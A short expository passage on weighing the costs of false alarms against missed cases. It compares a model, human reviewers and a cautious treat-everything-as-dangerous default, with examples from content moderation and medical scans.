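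A cautious default, treating every case as dangerous, uses no reviewer time. Suppose half of the 200 cases in group A are dangerous, and each false alarm counts as 1 point of harm and each missed dangerous case as 10. If the model's errors are evenly divided between the two kinds, it misses 50 dangerous cases and raises 50 false alarms, for a total of 550 points. Reviewers with 52% accuracy and the same balance of errors would total 528 points. The cautious default would produce 100 false alarms and no misses, for a total of only 100 points.

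The organisation should therefore measure the gain from review against the best automatic decision, which is not always the answer the model rates most likely. A model whose threshold was set for these costs would already treat the whole group as dangerous, and ordinary review would make the result worse.

A default is much less attractive when both kinds of error are serious. Removing every ambiguous post would silence many people who broke no rule, and leaving them all up would teach abusers to write ambiguously. Treating every unclear scan as suspicious moves work from the radiologists who read scans to whoever does the further tests, so any estimate of the harm from false alarms has to include their time. Sometimes there is an intermediate step, such as repeating a blurred scan or limiting how widely a post spreads until a moderator has seen the conversation around it.
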